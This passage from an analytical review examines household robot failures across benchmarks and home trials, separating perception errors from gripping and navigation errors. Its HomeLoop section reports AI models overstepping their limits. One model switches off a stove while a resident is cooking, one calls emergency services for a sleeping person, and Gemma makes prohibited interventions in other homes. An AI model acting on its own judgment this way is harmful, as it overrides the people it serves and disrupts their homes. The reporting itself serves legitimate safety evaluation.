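*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a successor to OK-Robot from some of the same researchers, already included such a check. The robot retrieves the latest picture of the spot that best matches the query and runs a detector on it. If the detector does not find the object, the robot reports "object not found" and starts exploring. On a set of recorded queries, the lookup was right 70.6% of the time with the check and 59.2% without it. Five people averaged 81.9% on the same queries, so some of the remaining errors probably come from queries that are hard for anyone.

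DynaMem updates its map as it drives, deleting an object when the camera sees through the spot where it used to be. In tests in three lab rooms, where researchers moved objects between rounds, DynaMem succeeded in 70% of 30 trials and OK-Robot in 30%. OK-Robot failed in 53.3% of its trials because it could not find an object that had moved, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem. These failures come from an outdated map, although they look like recognition failures in a log. The ten-home trial was unlikely to reveal them because researchers scanned each room just before testing.

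DynaMem then succeeded in 9 of 17 trials in two New York apartments. In two of the eight failures, the robot did not find the object or confused it with another. In two more, it parked in a poor position for gripping. Manipulation failed in three, and the robot misplaced the object in one.

### Failure counts from later systems

Few later papers report causes of failure in enough detail to compare. *BINDER*'s 120 trials, described earlier, took place in an office with a robot that monitors a video feed while it works. In three failures the robot did not detect the object, and in two more it went to the wrong place or found nothing there. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports that 78.3% of 60 episodes with a physical robot succeeded. Only two failed because the vision model misinterpreted the scene. The system's weakest skill was opening things, which worked in 63.3%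 of 120 attempts.

| System | Setting | Trials | Failures | Failures linked to recognition | Per 100 trials | Failure share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-Robot | Ten homes, as found | 171 | 70 | 26 | 15 | 37% (27% to 49%) |
| DynaMem | Two homes | 17 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 25% (7% to 59%) |
| *BINDER* | Office | 120 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 19% (9% to 38%) |
| *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* | Physical robot | 60 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 15% (4% to 42%) |

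The definitions differ between rows. OK-Robot's 26 are all of its navigation failures, and counting the same way would give DynaMem 4 of 8, or 50%. The intervals are too narrow where several failures come from the same home. Nobody recorded whether the objects belonged to kinds that the robot's software had learned, so these shares don't measure the share due to unknown kinds.

The rate per 100 trials is easier to interpret than the share because it does not depend on the number of dropped objects. It fell from 15 to 3 or 4. Some of this improvement is surely real, since the later robots look again when something seems wrong. But the two lowest rates do not come from homes filled with a family's own belongings. *BINDER*'s examples involve an apple, a banana and a Coke can, which are easier to name than a wooden workout gripper, one of the objects that OK-Robot's map could not locate.

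*BINDER* also tested its system in two real homes, a studio and a three-room apartment, with ten trials in each. Every trial required moving three objects, and the researchers shifted objects or receptacles while the robot worked. The system completed 70% of the trials in the studio and 80% in the apartment, or about 89% and 93% per object if the three objects succeed or fail independently. DynaMem completed 30% and 50% of the same tasks, and OK-Robot completed 20% in each home. The breakdown of causes covers only the office.

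Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that poor coordination between driving and gripping, rather than perception, is now a dominant bottleneck. They ran 60 trials in a laboratory and a home office, with five categories of everyday objects. Their robot, which adjusts its parking position to suit the arm and tries again after errors, succeeded in 71.7% of the trials, compared with 53.3% for a version of OK-Robot that used the same perception software.

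The comparison shows that better parking and retries help a lot. It can't show how many of the remaining failures perception caused, because both robots had the same perception. The paper gives a 70% success rate for the finding step in both systems. That is lower than *ANCHOR*'s overall success rate, so it can't be a share of the same 60 trials and can't be used to calculate the share of failures that perception caused. Jiang and colleagues name two main kinds of remaining failure but don't count them: the vision model confuses objects with similar textures in cluttered scenes, and the depth camera misjudges reflective surfaces. Both can happen with familiar kinds of objects.

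Ordinary objects can also be hard to find. *OpenGuide* (2025) tested a search robot for people with visual impairments in one home, with six sets of tasks that each named two or three objects. The robot found about half of what it looked for. It found a microwave and a bowl in all three tries at one task, but a bottle and a potted plant in only one of three tries at another. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), which used simulated homes, Feng, Xie and colleagues found that detection, rather than the search itself, limited success for four of their ten target categories: books, bottles, clocks and cups. They left those four out of their main comparison.

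## What a test apartment and simulated homes can isolate: HomeRobot and later benchmarks

Yenamandra and colleagues ran all of HomeRobot's physical tests in a controlled three-room apartment, not a lived-in home, and recorded where each object and the robot started so that they could repeat the trials. Because researchers choose the objects in such an apartment, the tests can't show how often a robot meets unfamiliar things among a family's belongings. But the researchers can decide in advance which kinds of object are new to the robot, which nobody did in OK-Robot's ten homes. In a simulated version of the task, they can also give the robot the correct labels.

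### Twenty trials per baseline

HomeRobot's task is to move a named object from one piece of furniture to another, for example a cup from the couch to the table. The robot starts without a map. It has to find the object, pick it up, find the right kind of furniture and put the object there.

The simulated version contains 2,535 objects in 129 categories. The researchers randomly picked 85 categories for training and kept the other 44 as unseen categories for testing. In the apartment they used eight categories, five seen in training and three unseen (the lemon, toy drill and Rubik's cube mentioned earlier). About a third of the categories were therefore new in both versions.

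They tested two baseline systems. One relied on hand-written rules and a motion planner, and the other on skills it had learned by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. Both used the same open-vocabulary detector, Detic. The published success rates for each step show where the 20 physical trials per baseline ended:

| How the trial ended | Rule-based baseline | Learned baseline |
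|---|---|---|
| Did not find the object | 6 | 6 |
| Found the object but did not pick it up | 7 | 5 |
| Picked it up but did not find the goal furniture | 1 | 3 |
| Reached the furniture but did not place the object | 3 | 2 |
| Succeeded | 3 | 4 |

The robot failed to find the object in 12 of the 33 failures, or 36%. That is close to the share of OK-Robot's failures that began with a failed lookup, but the categories don't match exactly. The learned baseline sometimes stopped exploring before the object came into view, so the detector could not have labeled it. Yenamandra and colleagues write that Detic caused many failures by misclassifying things, but they don't count them. They also report the physical results for all objects together, so we can't tell whether the lemon was harder to fetch than the cup. Even if they had separated the results, 20 trials per baseline would have been enough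 to show only a very large difference.

### Giving the robot the correct labels

The simulated trials are more informative about causes. Yenamandra and colleagues tested four combinations of rule-based and learned skills. They ran each combination with Detic and with ground-truth perception, in which the simulator supplies the correct outline and category of everything in view. The combination that used only learned skills succeeded in 14.8% of trials with ground truth and 0.4% with Detic.

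Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey (2024), in *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report*, analyzed this gap before trying to close it. Their figures for the learned baseline differ somewhat, perhaps because they come from an earlier version of the HomeRobot paper. Kuzma and colleagues describe the drop in overall success as tenfold, and their results for each step explain why it is so large. Each rate below counts only the trials that reached that step.

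| Step | Success with ground truth | Success with Detic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object | 55.7% | 19.8% | 2.8 |
| Pick it up | 90.1% | 59.6% | 1.5 |
| Find the goal furniture | 70.1% | 53.4% | 1.3 |
| Place the object | 33.0% | 12.7% | 2.6 |
| **Whole task** | **11.6%** | **0.8%** | **14.5** |

No step got more than three times worse, but the losses multiply over the four steps.

Perfect perception would have prevented only about 11% of the failures, even though success was ten times lower without it. Out of 100 trials, the robot failed about 99 times with Detic and about 88 times with ground truth. Most of the failures that perfect perception would not have prevented had a second cause later in the task, such as a narrow passage or an unstable placement. Perception mattered more in the first step, where the robot failed to find the object in about 80 of 100 trials with Detic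 and 44 with ground truth. It therefore accounts for up to 45% of the failures at that step. Readers need both success rates to work out a failure share from a tenfold drop in success.

Even these figures overstate what correct names alone would achieve, because the simulator also supplied exact outlines, which tell the robot where things are, and because the learned skills had trained only with ground truth, without a detector's mistakes. Kuzma and colleagues noticed that Detic's outline of an object could vanish from one frame to the next, which never happens in training, and that the robot then behaved unpredictably. The learned skill that moves the robot into gripping position took about 20 to 26 steps with ground truth and more than 100 with Detic.

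The rule-based search was less affected by these mistakes. With ground truth, it found the object less often than the learned search (about 55% against 66%), but with Detic it did so more often (29% against 22%). Yenamandra and colleagues credit its map, which combines detections from many frames, so a single wrong label matters less. Part of the learned baseline's drop therefore came from input that its movement skills had not been trained on, even when the object itself was an ordinary cup.

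### Why new categories made no difference

In an appendix, Yenamandra and colleagues divide the simulated results into new examples of seen categories and examples of unseen categories. They found no large difference. Averaging their four combinations of skills gives these rates for finding the object:

| Perception | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 60.3% | 60.3% |
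| Detic | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Switching from ground truth to Detic cost about 39 percentage points for both groups. The finding step is the best place to compare them, because with Detic whole-task success was between 0% and 1.4%, too low to reveal anything. (In three of the four Detic rows, the figure for all objects is higher than the figures for both groups, so it can't be their average. It probably comes from a different set of trials.)

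The unseen categories were missing only from the movement skills' training data, and those skills don't identify objects from pictures. They receive depth images, outlines from the detector and, for finding and handling the object, a CLIP vector for its name. The detector, Detic, does identify objects from pictures, but it was trained on separate data covering about twenty thousand classes. Perception can therefore be a major cause of failure even if the unseen categories add almost no failures.

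Two other choices made the unseen categories easier than the name suggests. The researchers divided the categories at random, so the unseen group includes ordinary things such as plates and vases. In a real home, rare kinds of objects are more likely to be missing from the training data, and they may also look odd or be hard to describe. The researchers also gave Detic the names of the target object and the furniture in every trial, so the target was always on the detector's list, unlike the roughly 60 objects in OK-Robot's trials that had no specific label.

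So the result does not show that a robot can handle kinds of objects its detector has never learned. A fair test would need objects that are missing from the detector's training data but match familiar ones in size and position. Such a test is hard to arrange when the detector was trained on much of the web.

Most of Detic's errors were probably failures to recognize familiar kinds of object in poor views. Kuzma and colleagues found that switching to Detic hurt the search for small objects far more than the search for furniture. Example frames in the HomeRobot paper show Detic failing to detect objects consistently, even from positions where the robot should be able to see them.

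### What the competition teams changed

HomeRobot's developers then organized the competition described earlier, at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. Yenamandra and colleagues report that 61 teams took part. The best team, UniTeam, succeeded in 27 of 250 simulated trials (10.8%), and the better baseline succeeded in 2 (0.8%).

UniTeam kept the Detic detector and improved the software around it, largely without machine learning of its own. With a single confidence threshold, the robot either overlooked objects or mistook other things for the goal furniture, so the team set a lower threshold for objects and a higher one for furniture. The robot also looked around again after a failed pick and checked whether it was holding anything before driving on. The team made these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown, but the total gain suggests that with suitable software,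 many detection errors need not end a task and may delay the robot by only a few seconds.

Confidence thresholds did not solve the problem, because Detic often identified the wrong piece of furniture as the goal with very high confidence. In one example it labelled the floor as a table, and the robot would have tried to place a knife there. UniTeam dealt with this by ignoring any "table" at floor height. All the furniture categories appeared in training, so high-confidence errors can occur even with familiar categories. A safety layer that asks for help only when the detector is unsure would miss these errors.

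Another of UniTeam's changes raises a safety problem. When the detector could not find the goal furniture at the last step, the robot put the object on any flat surface in front of it. This makes sense in a competition that counts successful placements, but in a home the robot might leave a knife on a child's table.

In a survey, many teams named previously unseen objects as the hardest part of detection, which seems to contradict the appendix. The teams' methods may explain the discrepancy. Kuzma and colleagues (Team KuzHum) retrained a second detector on 50,000 simulated pictures and kept Detic for the categories they could not train on. Such a system treats seen and unseen categories differently, whereas the original baseline did not. But the teams gave opinions rather than error counts, so we can't use their answers to measure how much harder unseen objects were to detect.

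KuzHum's retraining shows how much improved object detection could help. With both detectors together, the robot found the object in 38.4% of trials instead of 19.8%, and overall success rose from 0.8% to 4%. The second detector had scored 0% on its own. Retraining the placing skill raised overall success further, to 5.2%.

The team also examined 32 failed placements by the original learned baseline. In eight, the object did not come to rest stably, and in seven the robot missed the furniture. Only three failed because a detector mislabelled the furniture, while five failed because the simulator's data did not mark the furniture as a valid place to put things. UniTeam found the same fault with a bathroom sink that was not labelled as a sink in the ground truth. Because ground-truth labels can be incomplete, an analyst who trusts them will attribute some of the benchmark's errors to the robot.

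The physical stage adds little evidence, since each team had only three runs and the learned baseline did better than the winner. Testing took about ten hours, and the organizers had time for only three of the ten room layouts they had prepared.

### Failures of learned policies on BEHAVIOR-1K

Many newer robots use learned policies, which researchers can test on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities. Its 2025 competition had 50 tasks, including putting shoes on a rack and cooking bacon, and supplied 10,000 demonstrations by people controlling the robot remotely.

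The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that they scored 26%, including partial credit, and fully completed about 12% of the trials. They replaced the language input to their policy with a learned code for each of the 50 tasks. They also note that the competition had no unseen object categories. The policy therefore never met an unknown kind of object, but it still got into situations it could not handle.

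Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures in 15 of the tasks. Clumsy gripping and releasing caused about a third. The next most common problem was doing steps in the wrong order, followed by strange behavior that probably began when the robot entered a state unlike any in its training data. The robot entered such states easily because the demonstrations contained only successes. For example, a robot that closed its gripper on empty air often got stuck, since the demonstrations almost never showed anyone opening the gripper again. The team added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage where the demonstrations never had it closed, which alone roughly doubled the success rate in selected tasks where missed grips were common.

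For a learned policy, an empty gripper can be further outside the training data than an unusual garlic press. Counting only unfamiliar objects in a trial would miss this kind of failure.

In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the same policy and sorted its failures into the ten categories mentioned earlier. Failed grips were the most common, and collisions and steps done in the wrong order were also frequent. The policy sometimes mixed up whole tasks, placing a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. The researchers do not single out confusion between objects as a leading cause of failure.

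Other studies give very different shares for errors of this kind. *Failing Forward* (2026) examined 424 attempts from 150 failed runs of a learned policy. The robot handled the wrong object in 22 of those attempts, or 5%. In *APT* (2026), π0.5, the policy that Larchenko and colleagues had built on, failed all 20 trials of a test that chained several tasks. Eight of those failures (40%) involved the instructed target, and the other 12 came from doing the wrong part of the task or switching at the wrong time. One common error was confusing a grape with an eggplant when their colors overlapped.

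*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) ran 70 trials per method on a physical robot. Matching the instruction to the wrong object was the main cause of failure for every method, while the detector caused only occasional failures. These mismatches resemble OK-Robot's six reworded requests, where the object was on the map but the software chose another one.

These shares differ mainly because each test makes a different step difficult, such as gripping or choosing among similar objects, and most failures happen at the difficult step. None of the three tests gives a failure share for household work in general or separates unknown kinds of object from familiar ones.

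The BEHAVIOR-1K recordings also show that a success score reveals little about safety. The researchers reran the winning policy on 20 tasks and counted unsafe handling, such as dropping a fragile object or tipping over a bottle. It happened in 17 tasks, but penalizing it lowered the average score only from 25.6% to 23.9%. In many cases the robot also failed that part of the task, so there was no credit to deduct.

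The scores also vary between runs. When the researchers reran the published policy on all 50 tasks, the results for three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect that small random changes in the simulator's lighting and rendering caused the differences. A gain of a few points on a single task is therefore weak evidence that a robot has become better at recognizing things.

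### Moving the same tasks to ten other homes

A simulator can also keep a task the same and change the home around it. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a vision-language model that receives sensor readings and camera images from the home and directs a robot. The 20 tasks include ordinary requests, such as fetching medicine, and alerts with several possible causes. A smoke alarm, for example, may be due to a pan that is heating dangerously, a pan already on fire, somebody frying dinner, or a faulty sensor. Switching off the stove is right in the first two cases, but during normal cooking it counts as a prohibited intervention and the model fails the task.

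The simulator supplies correct labels for objects that are large enough in the image, not too hidden and well enough lit. This removes most detector errors, yet the six models that ElMallah and colleagues tested failed 122 of 240 trials in the main house. In 42 of the failures, the model did something the task prohibited. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, switched off the stove within 0.6 seconds of the alarm, before it had looked at an image, both when a pan was burning and when a resident was cooking.

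In an experiment that reverses HomeRobot's comparison, ElMallah and colleagues removed the pictures and left the models with only the correct labels. Astra then completed 9 of 20 tasks instead of 12, and Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, completed 8 instead of 11. The labels covered objects and people's postures but not flames, colors or what a person was lying on. Astra called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed. Each model had only one run, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the errors show why a safety rule may need more than correct object names.

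ElMallah and colleagues then tested Gemma in ten other simulated homes, using only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program with full information could complete. Gemma completed 73 of them, or 42.0%. If it had done as well on each task as it did in the main house, it would have completed 105, or 60.3%. It failed in 40 combinations where it had completed the same task in the main house, and succeeded in 8 where it had failed the task there.

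Chance alone probably doesn't explain this decline. Gemma had attempted each of the 20 tasks twice in the main house, and 19 gave the same result both times. Success fell from 70.6% to 47.1% on alarms about fire or water, and from 66.7% to 40.0% on residents' requests. Results for the other three groups of tasks did not change.

Some of the failed requests involved familiar objects in bad conditions. In two homes, the mug Gemma had to put away was in a dark office, and the simulated perception system did not report it because the image was too dim. In one home, Gemma requested detections 31 times before switching on the light. It then put the mug on the dining table instead of the coffee table.

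The prohibited interventions matter more for safety. Gemma made none in its two runs in the main house but made them in 15 trials in the other homes. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried that task. It also interrupted the cooking in the main house when the researchers changed the conditions by showing it the cost of each action or removing the images. A safety test only in the main house, under the conditions of those two runs, would have missed these interventions.

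The number of prohibited interventions still doesn't measure danger. ElMallah and colleagues point out that an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency each count as one failure, although their consequences differ greatly. Spoiling dinner, for example, matters far less to a family than failing to call for help during a fire. Gemma made only 1 of the 20 required emergency calls across all its trials in the main house.

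## Learned policies in unfamiliar homes: from Dobb-E to Helix 2.5

Several teams have tested learned policies in real homes where the robot had never worked before. These trials are closer to family use than tests in a simulator or a test apartment, but they are harder to interpret. A learned policy has no list of labels, so when it fails with a garlic press, the log may contain no wrong label to inspect.

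### What counts as unfamiliar without a word list

For a learned policy, out-of-vocabulary has to mean far from the training data, with no natural cutoff. A policy trained on many mugs will probably manage a new mug and may manage a gravy boat, because it also has a handle. An analyst therefore has to choose a cutoff, for example by calling an object new if nothing of its kind appears in the training data. Usually only the developer can check this, because it requires searching the data.

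The answer also depends on which training data the analyst searches. Many policies learn in stages from web pictures, recordings of people or other robots, and demonstrations of the task itself. A plastic dinosaur could appear in thousands of web photographs but in none of the demonstrations. The policy might then find the dinosaur when asked for it but grip it badly.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests cases of this kind. In one, the robot data covers putting eggs in cartons, but only videos of people show how to sort them into cartons by color. The policy learned to use such videos only after training on diverse robot data. So a policy may be unable to use what its training data shows about a kind of object or situation.

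Without labels to correct, the closest substitute for a rerun is to train the policy a second time with recordings from the test home included, and to run both versions on the same tasks. If $S_{\text{new}}$ is the success rate without those recordings and $S_{\text{known}}$ the rate with them, the share of failures that the recordings prevent is

$$\frac{S_{\text{known}} - S_{\text{new}}}{1 - S_{\text{new}}}$$

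If the recordings raise the success rate from 70% to 79%, for example, they prevent 9 of every 30 failures, or 30%. This share covers everything the recordings made familiar, including the lighting and furniture height, so unknown objects may account for only a small part of it.

### Dobb-E: five minutes of demonstration per task

Some of the researchers behind OK-Robot had earlier built Dobb-E, which learns each task in the home where it will do it. Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues describe it in *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023). A person demonstrates the task for about five minutes with a hand-held grabber that carries an iPhone. The software then spends about fifteen minutes adapting a vision model already trained on 13 hours of recordings from 22 other homes. In ten homes in and around New York, the robot attempted 109 tasks and succeeded 81% of the time.

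At five minutes per task, demonstrations took almost an hour in the average home. They showed the same drawer or cabinet that the robot later had to open, so the trial removed most of the novelty by design. The 81% therefore measures how well the robot learns from a few examples rather than how often it would meet something unfamiliar.

The failures are still informative because they involved objects the robot had just trained on. Shafiullah and colleagues list strong shadows and the uneven quality of demonstrations by non-experts among the difficulties. A shadow can make a familiar drawer look different from the training images, for example if someone records the demonstration in the morning and the robot works in the late afternoon.

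With this approach, each unfamiliar task in a family's home requires about twenty minutes of preparation. That may be fine for a dishwasher that stays for ten years, but it is not much use for a parcel that arrives one day and is recycled the next.

### Robot Utility Models: no recordings from the test home

In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Etukuru, Naka and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Dobb-E, dropped the per-home demonstrations. They trained one policy for each of five tasks: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, picking up napkins, picking up paper bags and standing fallen objects upright. The policies succeeded 90% of the time on average in new places without further training. The researchers credit the variety and quality of the demonstrations more than the choice of learning algorithm.

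The objects were new to the policies, but most were of a kind the policies had trained on. The cabinet policy, for example, was tested on new cabinets but not on a different kind of object, such as a suitcase. The 90% can't be compared with Dobb-E's 81% to show that home demonstrations are unnecessary, because the 90% covers five tasks and the 81% covers 109.

Part of the success came from retries. After each attempt, a separate vision model classified the result as a success or failure, and the robot tried again if it had failed. Retrying is sensible, but it hides encounters with unfamiliar objects. If the robot fails on an odd handle the first time and succeeds the second, the log records a success. Anyone counting these encounters would need the outcome of every first attempt.

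### π0.5: objects missing from the robot data

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a policy that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots, like those in the tests, doing household work, plus data from other robots and the web. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training phase.

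The company ran two evaluations. In one, the robot did ordinary cleaning tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink. In the other, it had to move objects named in the instruction into a drawer, and these objects came from outside the training distribution. To find out which data mattered, the company also trained versions that each left out one data source. "Followed" below means that the robot's behavior matched the instruction, whether or not it completed the step.

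| Training data | Cleaning: followed | Cleaning: succeeded | Unfamiliar objects: followed | Unfamiliar objects: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without the older data from other robot types | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full policy did better with unfamiliar objects than with cleaning, but moving one named object into a drawer is probably simpler than cleaning up a bedroom floor. The result therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar objects are easier, and comparing rows is more useful than comparing the two tasks.

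Without the web data, the policy did 1 percentage point worse in cleaning and 20 points worse with unfamiliar objects. Applying the formula above to web data instead of home recordings, the web data prevented (94 − 74) / (100 − 74) = 77% of the failures that the policy had without it. Of the figures from these home trials, this is the closest to a share of failures caused by unknown kinds of object. But it describes a version of the policy that nobody would choose to put in a home, tested on unfamiliar objects only. The share would be lower in an ordinary home, where most objects are familiar.

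The full policy still failed with 6% of the unfamiliar objects. Its follow rate was also 94%, so if success requires following the instruction, practically all of these failures began with the robot doing something other than what it was told. It may have taken the wrong object, or it may have ignored the instruction, which can also happen with a familiar object such as a spoon.

The version in the last row of the table had all the web pictures, yet it followed only a third of the instructions about unfamiliar objects. A policy can have plenty of pictures of an object in its training data and still fail to connect them to movements. Engineers who check only whether a vision model can name the objects in a kitchen will therefore overestimate what the robot recognizes in practice.

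Physical Intelligence also varied the number of homes and other environments in the training data. Performance in the test homes rose steadily as environments were added, and after about 100 it nearly matched that of a version trained directly on data from the test environments. This implies that unfamiliar surroundings caused few of the remaining failures. The result is good evidence about what kitchens and bedrooms have in common, but weaker evidence about rare things, because a few cleaning tasks in a few homes would seldom include any.

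π0.5 makes some of its failures easier to trace than other policies do. Before moving, it writes a short command to itself, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces movements one second at a time. If it writes "pick up the pillow" while facing a sleeping cat, an analyst has a wrong label to inspect after all. If the command is right and the pillow slips, the fault probably lies in the movement. The company reports mistakes of both kinds. A home trial that stored these commands and counted the wrong ones could produce at least a lower bound on the failure share.

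A later model from the company, π0.7, follows varied instructions in unseen environments, including instructions for multi-step tasks involving kitchen appliances. It can also transfer skills between robots, such as folding laundry with a robot that has no training data for that task. A task can therefore be new to the robot but not to the policy, so a trial report has to state which sense of "new" it uses.

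### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

The largest trial of this kind came from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. On September 17, 2026, its founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its Figure 03 robots were working in them "without any new training". Figure first trained the robots' policy, Helix 2.5, on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. It then trained a separate version for each of three tasks, using data from outside the 30 homes, and kept each version fixed across all of them.

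The counts come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's write-up. The last column is for a comparison policy with the same design and task data but no training on Index.

| Task | What counts as success | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
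| Bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| **All** | | **237 of 420 (56%)** | **35 of 420 (8%)** |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the last figure, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.)

A trial counted as a failure if the robot folded a towel but did not get it into the basket, or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

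Strict scoring makes the toys look harder than they were. If each toy succeeded or failed independently, a 40% chance of getting about 14 toys into the basket implies a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. Failures actually tend to cluster, for example when a robot gets stuck behind a sofa and leaves five toys on the floor. The toys account for 84 of the 183 failures mainly because each trial contained so many of them, so these counts are not evidence that varied shapes confused the robot. π0.5's 83%, by contrast, is an average over the steps of a task. A robot that succeeded at 83% of steps would complete a task with five independent steps 39% of the time.

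#### How new were the toys and towels?

Figure's evaluators supplied the toys, towels and bedding, and used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in the homes. They set the supplied objects aside before the trials, used an AI model to look for them in the task training data, and then had people review the result. They scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables and did not control how the towels lay. The other trials described here did not include such a careful check that the objects were new.

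The check makes the encounter rate easy to state if novelty means an unseen instance. In each toy trial, the robot met 13 to 15 objects that were not in its task data, which was practically every object it handled. However, all of them were toys, and the robot had learned to pick up toys. How many belonged to an unseen category depends on how finely one divides toys, since a plush rabbit and a plastic truck differ about as much as many household objects do.

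The evaluators compared the objects with the task data, not with Index. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that none of the three tasks made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for training, but Index is large. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week and add about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is about 50,000 hours per day, and 1.9% of that would be almost 1,000 hours. Helix 2.5 may therefore have trained on many towels, even if none were the ones used in the test.

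Figure set out to collect varied data. It writes in *Introducing Index* that it first tried to buy data, but vendors could not supply enough quantity, diversity or quality. A collection like this probably covers much of what people handle every day. It is also nearly impossible for outsiders to judge whether an object is new to the robot, because they cannot search the recordings for, say, a garlic press.

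#### What the 183 failures can tell us

Tencent Technology and DeepTech's *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026) both summarize Figure's write-up at length, but neither gives a count of failures by cause. We therefore can't tell how many of the 183 failures began with an overlooked toy, a dropped towel, or the time limit. We also can't tell how many ended in a safety intervention, which would be the most useful number for a designer. A person may have stepped in because the robot was losing its balance or about to pull down a lamp.

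The comparison policy failed 385 times and the policy trained on Index failed 183 times, so the training prevented roughly 52% of the failures. Success became almost seven times as common even though about half of the failures remained, and the same arithmetic applies to HomeRobot's tests with correct labels. The comparison can't isolate how many failures were prevented by better recognition, because recordings of people could have taught the policy what towels look like, how cloth moves when somebody pulls it, or where to stand beside a bed.

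The tasks also required little recognition. To clear a living room, the robot had to tell toys from furniture and floor, but not one toy from another, whereas OK-Robot had to pick out a particular bottle when someone asked for it. The rule for success counts toys in the basket, so a robot that also put in a pill bottle from under the sofa could still pass. The trial therefore can't show whether the robot would recognize an object that doesn't belong there.

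The rented homes may have been tidier than a family's. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports successes in all 30, but its reporter thought the homes still looked a lot like well-lit show homes. The test controlled what lay on the floor, which is where a robot would be most likely to meet something unfamiliar in an ordinary home.

### Does failing 44% of the time show that the robot cannot generalize?

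GeekPark reports that two competitors publicly criticized the result. Tony Zhao, who heads the home robot company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work takes both generalization and reliability, and that a robot that fails almost half the time is not reliable. In a home with children, pets and breakable things, a robot that sometimes completes a task is far from one that a family can leave to do it unsupervised.

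Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded behavior, does not generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

Zhao's point stands whatever caused the failures, but Ensslen's does not follow from success rates in new homes alone, because nobody knows how often the same policy would have failed in a familiar one. Unfamiliarity would explain most of the failures if the policy succeeded 95% of the time in a home where it had trained, but almost none if it succeeded 58% of the time there, because the robot would then be bad at folding towels even in a familiar home.

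Figure has published something close to the missing comparison. On one task, it compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it worked. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate in the 30 unseen homes with half as much task-specific data. This suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem, at least for that task. But the two policies differ in more than where their training data came from. Helix 2.5 could be better overall and lose part of that advantage in unfamiliar homes, which would also produce similar success rates.

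Figure had already conceded part of the criticism, writing that the result does not mean general-purpose humanoid robots are a solved problem, according to Tencent Technology's summary. The company expects more data to help. It trained the policy on four amounts of Index data, each double the previous one, and the policy's error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with every doubling. Using the results from the three smaller amounts, Figure predicted the error at the largest to within 0.54% of the total change in error.

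This trend is evidence that robots can learn from recordings of people, but it does not show that rare objects will stop causing trouble. The prediction error is an average over many moments, most of which involve common things, so it can keep falling even if the policy gets no better at handling a garlic press. It also measures predicted movements, not completed tasks. For completed tasks, Figure compared only two conditions, with Index and without it.

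The dispute is also about what a policy does in situations outside its experience. Helix 2.5 could recover from some errors by stepping back, changing its stance or walking around to the other side of the bed. GeekPark contrasts this with critics' worry that such policies may keep repeating a learned movement when something unexpected happens, without detecting why it failed. The robot that kept its gripper closed on empty air in the BEHAVIOR-1K competition did this. Counting the recoveries and endless repetitions in the 30 homes would help settle the question, and Figure could count them from its video, since Adcock posted about four hours of it.

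### Sunday's Memo and the families' own laundry

Zhao's company has taken the opposite approach and made one task very reliable. Its wheeled robot, Memo, folds clothes. In tests of its ACT-2 policy, published in July 2026, Memo succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). DeepTech reports that the tests covered nine types of clothing and homes the robot had not seen before, and warns against comparing this rate directly with Figure's 56%. Each of Memo's attempts involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them in a basket.

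The scoring explains only part of the difference. A robot that succeeds with 99.1% of garments would succeed with four in a row about 96% of the time, well above 62%. The rest could come from differences in the robot, the cloth, the basket, the time limits or the homes.

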